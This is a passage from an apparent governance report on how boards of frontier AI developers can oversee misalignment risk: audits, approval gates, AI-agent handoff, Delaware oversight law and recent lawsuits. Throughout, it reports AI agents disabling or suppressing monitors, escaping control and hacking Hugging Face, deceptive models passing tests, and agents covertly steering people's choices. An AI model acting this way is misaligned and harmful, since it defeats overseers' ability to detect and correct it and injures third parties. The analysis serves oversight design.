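OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a partly similar process. OpenAI may learn of an incident through automated monitoring or from employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", and response teams contain it and look for the cause. The framework doesn't specify how serious an incident must be before directors hear of it, though OpenAI's more detailed incident response plan may.

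Even a good reporting route can be slow. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A director might ask who had the authority to stop the run during that time, and whether they knew they had it.

### The case for internal audit

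Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may prefer to pass on good news. Schuett argues that internal audit would correct for this, and gives four reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead its board. Staff may not test for some abilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often also building it, and they want it to succeed. And most tests show what a model does but not why, so a deceptive model could pass.

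Auditors could examine how staff chose the tests and find out what other developers test for. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how far the tests generalise. They could also attend the meetings where staff interpret results, and auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves.

Schuett would also have them check whether the company follows its own safety framework, its published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks. These frameworks commit developers to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. Since a pause would be extremely expensive, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Reading the documents won't reveal whether staff treated the assessment as a formality, but interviews and attendance at meetings might.

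Schuett concedes that auditing causes friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have added weeks or months to that work by finding flaws in OpenAI's methods. Executives may also informally capture the auditors, even if the auditors are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI. In a footnote, Schuett also worries that companies may value being seen to have auditors more than what the auditors find.

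The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where studies associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies probably have better auditors, so these associations may overstate the effect of auditing. Fraud is also easier to detect than misalignment, because auditors have long known what it looks like.

### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes options for what internal auditors could examine. One is the model itself, for instance whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. Another is the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. A third is governance, meaning whether the right people make the decisions with the right information.

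Audits of the model provide the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss failures in the technical systems. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known security holes unpatched. In the invented case above, a governance audit would have confirmed that the company had a sound reporting rule, but it took an audit of the systems to find the missing logs.

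Timing is another reason to prefer broader audits. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half of that interval. An audit of one model could easily finish when its successor is nearly ready, whereas a finding about access controls would probably apply to both.

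They think a permanent audit chief who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. A wholly external team would look more independent, but the company would have to share its most sensitive information with outsiders. A wholly internal team would keep that information inside the company but would be less credible. Auditors recruited from the company's safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped to design. Arrangements can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had a largely internal one by 2024.

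Auditors normally have a right to see everything they need, which at an AI developer could include model weights. Because a leak of the weights could be catastrophic, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. They also explain how withholding each kind of information limits what an auditor can conclude. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can describe only what the company intends. Procedures and system documents show whether a control is well designed, but checking whether it works requires interviews, incident records and often technical logs. Auditors who can't get this evidence should tell the board that their assurance is limited.

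### How outside evaluation differs

External evaluators usually examine a particular claim about a model, such as whether it can hack a hardened system, under terms they and the company agree on. Internal auditors follow a plan that their chief proposes and the board approves, which can cover any part of the company. They later check whether managers fixed the problems they found. Their weaknesses are that the company employs them and that outsiders may never see their findings.

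An evaluator's independence also depends on the terms of the evaluation. Pistillo and colleagues describe METR's recent study of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research as the most extensive independent assessment to date. But redactions covered most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through the study. A board could prevent the second problem at its own company by requiring board consent before anyone narrows an audit.

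Internal audit and external assessment are becoming more alike. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols allow assessors to work securely on site and talk to employees, and they cover dispute resolution and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Embedded assessors may learn nearly as much as internal auditors would, and they can publish their findings. A board would still need someone permanent to follow up on those findings and to notice subjects that no assessor had agreed to cover.

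### Approval gates

Audits mostly review what a company has already done. To control what happens next, a company needs approval gates, which are points where work may not continue until a named person or body agrees. A developer could place these gates at training, internal deployment and public release.

| Gate | Who decides | Who can veto | Cost of waiting | Cost of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
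| Starting or continuing a training run | Chief scientist | Chief risk officer, and a board committee for the largest runs | Expensive chips stand idle or do less useful work | The model learns bad habits that every later safeguard must contain |
| Internal deployment | An executive outside research | Chief risk officer | Research slows down | A misaligned model gains access to the company's code and to its own successors |
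| Public release | Chief executive | Board committee | A rival may launch first | Harm reaches the public, and the company can't recall published weights |

Training is the hardest of these to control with one decision, because the model changes during training. The company would need further approvals at fixed intervals, or whenever a risk indicator crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, regardless of plans for release.

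In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be at that level in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had also just broken into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Two weeks is a sizeable delay when major models come out every 110 days, but OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which it would have needed to do anyway.

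The head of research is a poor choice to approve a model for internal use, since the research teams are the ones who want it. Approval should also come in stages. A company could start with a small group of staff and limited permissions, then require a new decision before each expansion. OpenAI could presumably pause its long-running model more easily because only a limited group of staff had access to it.

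A rushed release can cost a developer money, just as a late one can. Schuett notes that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those were ordinary factual errors, so the example proves little about misalignment, but a risk officer can cite it when colleagues assume that only delay costs money.

### Disputed choices

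Designs differ on whether the chief risk officer should report to the chief executive or the board. The best argument for reporting to the chief executive is that the officer then hears about decisions early. Launch decisions are made over weeks of ordinary meetings, and colleagues may speak less freely in front of someone they see as the board's informant. A chief executive can also make other managers cooperate, which is difficult for a board committee that meets every month or two.

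The argument for having the risk officer report to the board is that the officer may have to delay a launch the chief executive wants, and will find it hard to insist if the chief executive controls their job and pay. Some evidence from banks also favours a direct line to the board. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. A risk officer who answers only to those executives would not solve that problem. A sensible compromise is for the officer to work with the chief executive day to day, while only the board can appoint or dismiss the officer or set their pay. The power of dismissal probably matters most, since the officer will be wary of displeasing whoever holds it.

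People also disagree about whether directors need technical expertise themselves or can rely on expert staff. An expert director can recognise an evasive answer during the meeting and has a vote, whereas the board can ignore an adviser's warning. The OpenAI Foundation took the first approach when it put Paul Christiano on its Safety and Security Committee. But technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, directors are part-time, and many of the people who know enough have worked for the developers or hope to. Having one expert can also make a board worse if the other directors stop asking questions.

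The main argument for giving a board its own staff is that directors lack time. A director with the right background could see in an afternoon that Claim 1 in Anthropic's risk report, on covert capabilities, needs checking. Checking it would take weeks of work with test records and model transcripts, and no part-time director has that much time. A board therefore needs at least one or two directors who know what to ask, and a small staff of its own to find the answers. If it can have only one of these, expert directors seem the better choice, because they would at least know to ask for staff.

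Companies must also decide whether a board committee should approve decisions or only review them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The case for only reviewing is that managers act faster and remain clearly responsible. Directors who have approved a launch share the blame if it goes wrong, which makes them worse judges of it afterwards. If they must approve too much, they will also start to approve proposals without reading them.

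If a launch needs the committee's approval, a late or incomplete report delays it. If the committee only reviews launches, the launch goes ahead despite such a report unless directors have the courage to stop something already under way. That is a strong reason to require approval for the few steps that are hard to reverse. At one major release every 110 days, a committee would face three or four release decisions a year, plus decisions on the largest training runs and the first internal use of a much more capable model. It could leave routine updates to managers and review them afterwards.

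### Routes around management

All of these arrangements can fail if a manager decides that a problem isn't worth passing on. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead. Because the auditors are part of the company, the engineer could discuss confidential details with them without leaking anything, and they could then take the matter to the board. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit doesn't typically do this.

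A board could add protections of its own. Employees should be able to write directly to the committee's chair, and only the committee should be able to close a case. The board could also require the company to get the committee's consent before dismissing anyone within a year of their using the channel. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, which the company says was not about their safety concerns, shows why employees might want such a rule. Directors should also be wary if nobody uses the channel, since staff may not trust it.

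Better still, the company can list events that must be reported to the chair within a day, so that escalation doesn't depend on someone's courage. Examples include a breach of the risk tolerance, someone switching off a monitor, or the chief executive overruling the risk officer. Managers may add comments to the report, but they can't hold it back.

### When agents do the work and write the reports

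In the invented case, an engineer noticed the problem after wondering why a job had finished early. At a frontier developer, there may soon be no engineer checking. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, first the work, then the review of that work, and finally the decisions. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

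On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people already review very few transcripts. Monitors flag about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and roughly one in every one to two million overall.

A low share isn't alarming in itself, since most of the runs are presumably harmless. The problem is that AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees the 50, so the human reviewers mostly learn whether the filter chose well, and little about what it discarded. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them would take 100 weeks at the normal rate, though a company would surely speed up in an emergency.

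This affects every part of the three lines model. Research teams can't report behaviour they never see. The risk officer's figures come from AI monitors, and auditors also rely on AI when they use it to read millions of transcripts. By the time a report reaches the directors, AI agents may have run the experiment, analysed the results and drafted the summary. If a misaligned model could influence what those summaries include, it could mislead the board without escaping the developer's systems.

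A person at the end of the chain helps only if they form an independent judgement. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits an older finding from economics that people with formal authority tend to approve what their better-informed subordinates propose.

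There is also strong pressure to remove the person. Suppose that human steps took up a share h of the time a research project used to need, and that agents now do everything else almost instantly. The project can then go faster by at most

speed-up = 1/h

When the human share, h, is 10%, the limit is ten times the old speed. Cutting the share to 5% raises the limit to twenty times, and cutting it to 1% raises it to a hundred. Each approval the company removes therefore adds more speed than the one before, so the last few, which are likely to include the safety decisions, are the most tempting to remove. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

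Pistillo and colleagues want governments to make developers disclose how far handoff has gone. They work at Apollo Research, which tests developers' monitors and is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so they have some stake in more outside checking. Their measures would still be useful to a board. A company could plant flaws, such as a back door in some code, throughout its agents' work and count how many both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. American airport security similarly adds false images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. The count would probably make the checks look better than they are, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. The company could also track how long it takes, from an agent's action, for someone to fix the resulting problem, and tell the board when that time increases.

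The board's own job is to list the decisions that agents may never make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest decisions about large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns, and elsewhere mention any weakening of the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", without specifying which. Once a board has a list, it can ask for a record of every time an agent made one of these decisions. It can also have the auditors occasionally submit flawed proposals to the people responsible for them, including the directors, and count how often they reject the proposals.

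## What does company law already require of directors?

Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight. They must set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and they must respond to the warnings they receive. Directors who breach this duty can personally owe the company damages. Judges developed the duty in cases about medical kickbacks, money laundering, and the safety of ice cream and aeroplanes, so it's unclear how far it covers misalignment. No Delaware statute requires a company to have a chief risk officer, internal auditors or a list of decisions that AI agents may never make.

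### How the duty developed

The duty dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and reporting. As the law firm Akin explains in *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, this applies even to directors whose company has excused them from liability for carelessness. Most large companies excuse their directors in this way, but Delaware doesn't let them excuse bad faith.

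In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the duty. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, describes the two claims that shareholders have been able to bring since then:

- The directors failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
- The directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags.

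Both require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Trying to oversee a risk and doing it badly isn't enough. The directors in the worked example, who received an estimate of 0.1 missed actions a year when the true figure was 0.6, probably wouldn't be liable. A board that never asked for an estimate might be, and so might one that learned about the unmonitored cluster and did nothing.

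In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to senior executives (officers), in a case about the head of human resources at McDonald's and sexual harassment at the company. Officers are responsible only for their own areas, but they have to report serious warnings to those above them. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, says the decision substantially widened senior executives' personal exposure. At an AI developer, the executive most obviously exposed would be a head of research who learns that agents have been switching off their monitors and keeps it from the board.

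### What the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing lacked

Blue Bell Creameries sold only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. Three people died after eating its listeria-contaminated ice cream. According to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. The shareholder who sued said that none of the reports reached the board, and the board minutes for that year don't mention them.

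The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, according to Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019). A lower court had dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019. As quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court reasoned that if a board has made "no efforts" to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business, a court can infer that it didn't try in good faith.

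Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had food-safety procedures and government inspections. The court replied that these were evidence of what managers did, and the claim concerned the board. An AI developer could make the same mistake by running hundreds of alignment tests and sending none of the results to its directors.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, found that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. No board committee had the job of overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the aircraft's development to its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee"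 safety.

The claim about red flags concerned the five months between the crashes. *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), also from The D&O Diary, reports the allegation that the board ignored safety warnings after the first crash. A crash is an unusually clear warning, and an AI developer is more likely to get something like what OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Directors who heard that and asked no questions would be in a weak legal position, at least if the duty of oversight covers misalignment at all.

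The parties settled the Boeing case before trial for $237.5 million, paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee, separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and have at least three directors with relevant technical or safety expertise.

### Why plaintiffs rarely win

The court in *Caremark* called the claim that directors failed in their oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in Gentile and Christensen 2020). Part of the difficulty is procedural. Shareholders bring these cases as derivative suits, which means they sue on behalf of the company and it receives any damages. Normally the board decides whether the company sues. To take that decision away from the board, shareholders must usually show that at least half of the directors can't be trusted with it. In an oversight case, they tend to have to show that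 those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

Shareholders who sue directors for failed oversight must support their claims with specific facts before they can question anyone under oath. Their main evidence is whatever board papers they can obtain by asking to inspect the company's records. A 2025 change to Delaware law limited most such requests to formal board materials, which makes minutes very important. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court was willing to infer that information helpful to the directors "does not exist" if it was missing from the documents, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). A board that discusses a dangerous model informally and keeps no record may find it hard to prove that the discussion took place.

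Shareholders then have to establish bad faith, and most fail. Cases that get past this stage usually settle. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public-company director to reach trial, according to a September 2026 post by Yehonatan Shiman on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

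A working oversight system can protect directors even after a serious accident, as Boeing's second case shows. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and shareholders sued again. Zurn dismissed the claim in August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). This time the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and received regular reports on incidents, defects and employees' concerns. Directors were meant to hear of a serious safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as was practical.

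The shareholders argued that all this reporting had put the directors on notice. Zurn disagreed, because none of it showed continuing violations of law or a risk serious enough to require the directors to act. Much of it was unrelated to the cause of the blowout. Directors aren't liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

Under these two cases, an AI developer's directors are probably well protected if they receive regular risk reports, hold meetings about them and keep minutes, even if the reports turn out to be wrong. A forecast such as Christiano's 4% chance of catastrophe within a year would probably also count as a general risk. A report that agents disabled the monitor on a particular cluster twice last week looks more like a red flag. But the law does little to ensure that the reports are good, so a board could comply while spending most of its time on the wrong dangers.

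Company law also does not put the public first. Zurn wrote in 2021 that the main victims of the Boeing crashes were the dead and their families, but the suit concerned the money the company and its shareholders had lost. If an AI system escaped and mostly harmed people with no connection to its developer, a derivative suit could recover only the developer's own losses, and in the worst cases there might be no working court to hear it.

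### Is misalignment a legal risk or a business risk?

Courts treat directors who fail to oversee legal compliance very differently from directors who misjudge a business risk. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, shareholders claimed that its directors had ignored signs of the coming collapse. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim. The duty of oversight isn't meant to hold directors liable for "an inability to predict the future", as Perkins Coie puts it in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Gentile and Christensen read the decision as recognising a duty to oversee business risk in theory but making it extraordinarily hard to enforce.

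The closest precedent to an AI incident is probably the case of SolarWinds, a software company whose weak security allegedly let hackers reach its customers. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Association of Corporate Directors, the court called cybersecurity a business risk and said that directors are liable for failing to oversee such risks only if the failure violates "positive law", meaning an actual legal rule. The court also noted that the board had assigned responsibility for cybersecurity, which gave the directors a second defence.

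A developer's lawyers could use these cases to argue as follows:

1. The oversight duty mainly concerns compliance with the law.
2. Training a model that turns out to have unintended goals isn't, by itself, illegal.
3. Deciding how much to spend on detecting such goals, and when a model is safe enough to use, is therefore a business judgement.
4. Directors who get that judgement wrong, even very wrong, aren't liable unless they acted in bad faith.

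The most direct reply is an objection to the second step. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop using a model internally once the model's rate of serious unauthorised actions passes a threshold. The rate passes the threshold, the research team keeps using the model, and the board receives a report of this. The statute doesn't change the danger, but it means that directors who ignore the report are ignoring a breach of the law.

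Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards already face potential liability under the oversight duty if their companies deploy AI systems that improve themselves, and examines that liability in relation to SB 53. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Pierluigi Matera says that courts examine oversight more closely when the risk is critical to the business. No Delaware court appears to have applied the duty to misalignment yet. The directors' association considers it an open question what the duty requires when AI is more than a business risk, and thinks the 2021 Boeing decision only partly answers it.

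*Marchand* and Boeing both involved deaths from unsafe products, which judges may regard as different from losing money on mortgages. But food and aircraft are also heavily regulated, and the court in *Marchand* described food safety as a compliance issue. A judge who based the duty on the danger to life could extend it to dangerous AI without waiting for a statute, while one who based it on the regulations would look for a law that the developer had broken.

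An agent's own conduct might count as a violation of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would probably be a crime if a person did it deliberately. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, and it isn't obvious whose intent counts when a system acts against its developer's instructions. It is much easier to prove that a developer breached its safety framework.

So the reply is good when a company knowingly breaks its own framework, but weaker elsewhere, because developers write these frameworks themselves. A commitment to a specific threshold gives shareholders much more to cite later than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Careful lawyers may therefore advise a developer to promise less, though anyone worried about misalignment would want it to promise more. Directors could also read the framework narrowly and do nothing about a danger it doesn't mention.

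### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that also have a stated public purpose. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Each company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted that benefit.

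This gives directors room to be cautious. If the board of a public benefit corporation delays a model for six months and a shareholder complains about the lost revenue, the directors can answer that the law requires them to consider other people's interests too. Ordinary directors have much of the same freedom, since they can usually justify a delay as protecting the company's long-term value. The difference is greatest when caution would never benefit shareholders financially, for instance if a board permanently abandoned a very profitable but dangerous line of research.

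However, the statute doesn't require directors to choose caution. It treats them as having met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. Directors who heard the head of safety's objections and launched anyway would normally meet this standard. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the three interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors usually won't owe damages if their company has excused them from liability for carelessness.

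Very few people can enforce the requirement. The statute creates no duty to members of the public who care about the public benefit, even if the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. At a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made such a suit far more practical, because almost no one can afford 2% of a company that size. But the investors who now meet the threshold may be at least as likely to complain about too much caution as too little.

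### Developers outside Delaware

The law of the place where a company is incorporated generally sets its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. OpenAI has its headquarters in California but is incorporated in Delaware, as The Center Square notes in *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are also incorporated in Delaware.

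Some AI developers are incorporated outside Delaware, so their directors cannot assume that the Delaware cases describe their duties, though judges in other American states often look to Delaware for guidance. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and since 2025 Texas has let certain companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3%. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese.

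### The lawsuits over loss of control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

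California's suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

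The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add defendants later. The complaint names no director. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators, having publicly disclosed 27. It would be useful to know which figure the directors had, and when they got it. If California proves that OpenAI broke the law, shareholders will find it easier to present what happened as a compliance failure, though they would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

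Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued companies belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and no defendant had responded by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They may have trouble getting such an order because private plaintiffs under this law, unlike California, must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits name no directors either.

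In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, accusing them of concealing the risks ChatGPT poses to its users, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). These allegations do not concern loss of control.

### The lawsuits against directors

Shareholders have brought several derivative suits against the directors of companies that develop AI, over matters such as copyright and privacy rather than the risk that AI systems pursue unintended goals. In August 2026 an Apple shareholder accused directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. In September an Oklahoma pension fund sued Alphabet's directors over years of privacy violations, as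 Bot Mutiny reports in *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). In November another investor sued Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 others, according to Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026).

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendants | Subject | Directors or executives named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI companies, Altman | Harm to ChatGPT users | Yes |
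| August | Apple shareholder | Apple's directors and executives | Copyright | Yes |
| September | Oklahoma pension fund | Alphabet's directors and officers | Privacy | Yes |
| November | Four nonprofits | Companies of five developers | Loss of control and other catastrophic risks | No |
| November | California | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group | Loss of control | No |
| November | Alphabet shareholder | Pichai and 12 others | AI training data | Yes |

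The shareholders' choice of subjects fits the business-risk argument. Copyright and privacy are already covered by law, and a string of earlier cases can serve as red flags, while there is no comparable record of rulings on misalignment. In the November case, the investor alleges that Alphabet's board ignored warnings as copyright and biometric claims accumulated, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

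An older shareholder suit, over alleged antitrust violations, has already changed the board of one developer, Alphabet. In a 2025 settlement, the company agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, which its audit committee had overseen (Insurance Journal, 2025). A committee of senior executives would also deal with regulatory issues and report to Pichai. Alphabet promised to spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years.

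The $500 million figure is less impressive than it sounds. In its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Alphabet told the judge, Rita Lin, that the sum was a minimum and not additional money. It couldn't say exactly what it would have spent anyway, because it didn't track all of its compliance spending centrally. Lin later said at a hearing that she had thought the figure "looked pretty good" until she decided to ask about past spending, according to the *Preliminary Settlement Approval Hearing Transcript* (2025), published by Alphabet.

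The committee may prove more useful than the money because it gives the board an obvious place to send a report about a breached AI safety framework. It arose from antitrust concerns, but its directors are assigned to risk and compliance. Lin entered final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

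## What do AI laws and government agreements add?

Under Delaware law, directors are most exposed when they knowingly ignore a breach of an actual legal rule, and until recently there were very few legal rules about misaligned AI. The European Union, California and New York have now written some, and in September 2026 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. All four texts ask companies to manage severe risks from their models, but they differ in what they ask of directors. The EU's Code of Practice describes a board's role in some detail, California's law mentions directors in one place, and New York's gives them no job at all. The White House accord calls for a board committee but has no penalties. (OpenAI also has a separate agreement with two attorneys general, which binds no other developer.)

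### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act places these duties on the company, which it calls the "provider", and doesn't specify who inside the company should carry them out.

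The Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to do this. It probably can't ignore the Code altogether, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, so officials are likely to compare any alternative with it.

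In a chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) name four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code lists misalignment among the possible causes of loss of control, so a signatory can't leave it out of its risk assessment as too speculative.

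Companies in different European countries have different kinds of board, so the Code uses a phrase that fits all of them. Directors are the "management body in its supervisory function", and senior executives are the same body in its executive function. The Code then divides the work into four jobs:

- Oversight of the whole process goes to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
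- Responsibility for managing the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate.

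This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. The Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if it does all four jobs, but the company may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. The fourth job requires internal audit, which many developers still lacked in late 2025.

Directors and executives must also monitor whether the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may be the most useful of these for a board to follow. Safety researchers need the same scarce chips as the teams building the next model, and a board that never sees how managers divide them may not notice if the safety work shrinks. Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

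The Code is much vaguer about who must sign off on a model. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, but its own procedures determine who makes that finding. A board committee could review the process once a year while executives approved every model, and the company would arguably still be following the Code. The signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, usually by the time of release, but the Code is less specific about which documents the directors must see.

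### What the EU can do to a developer

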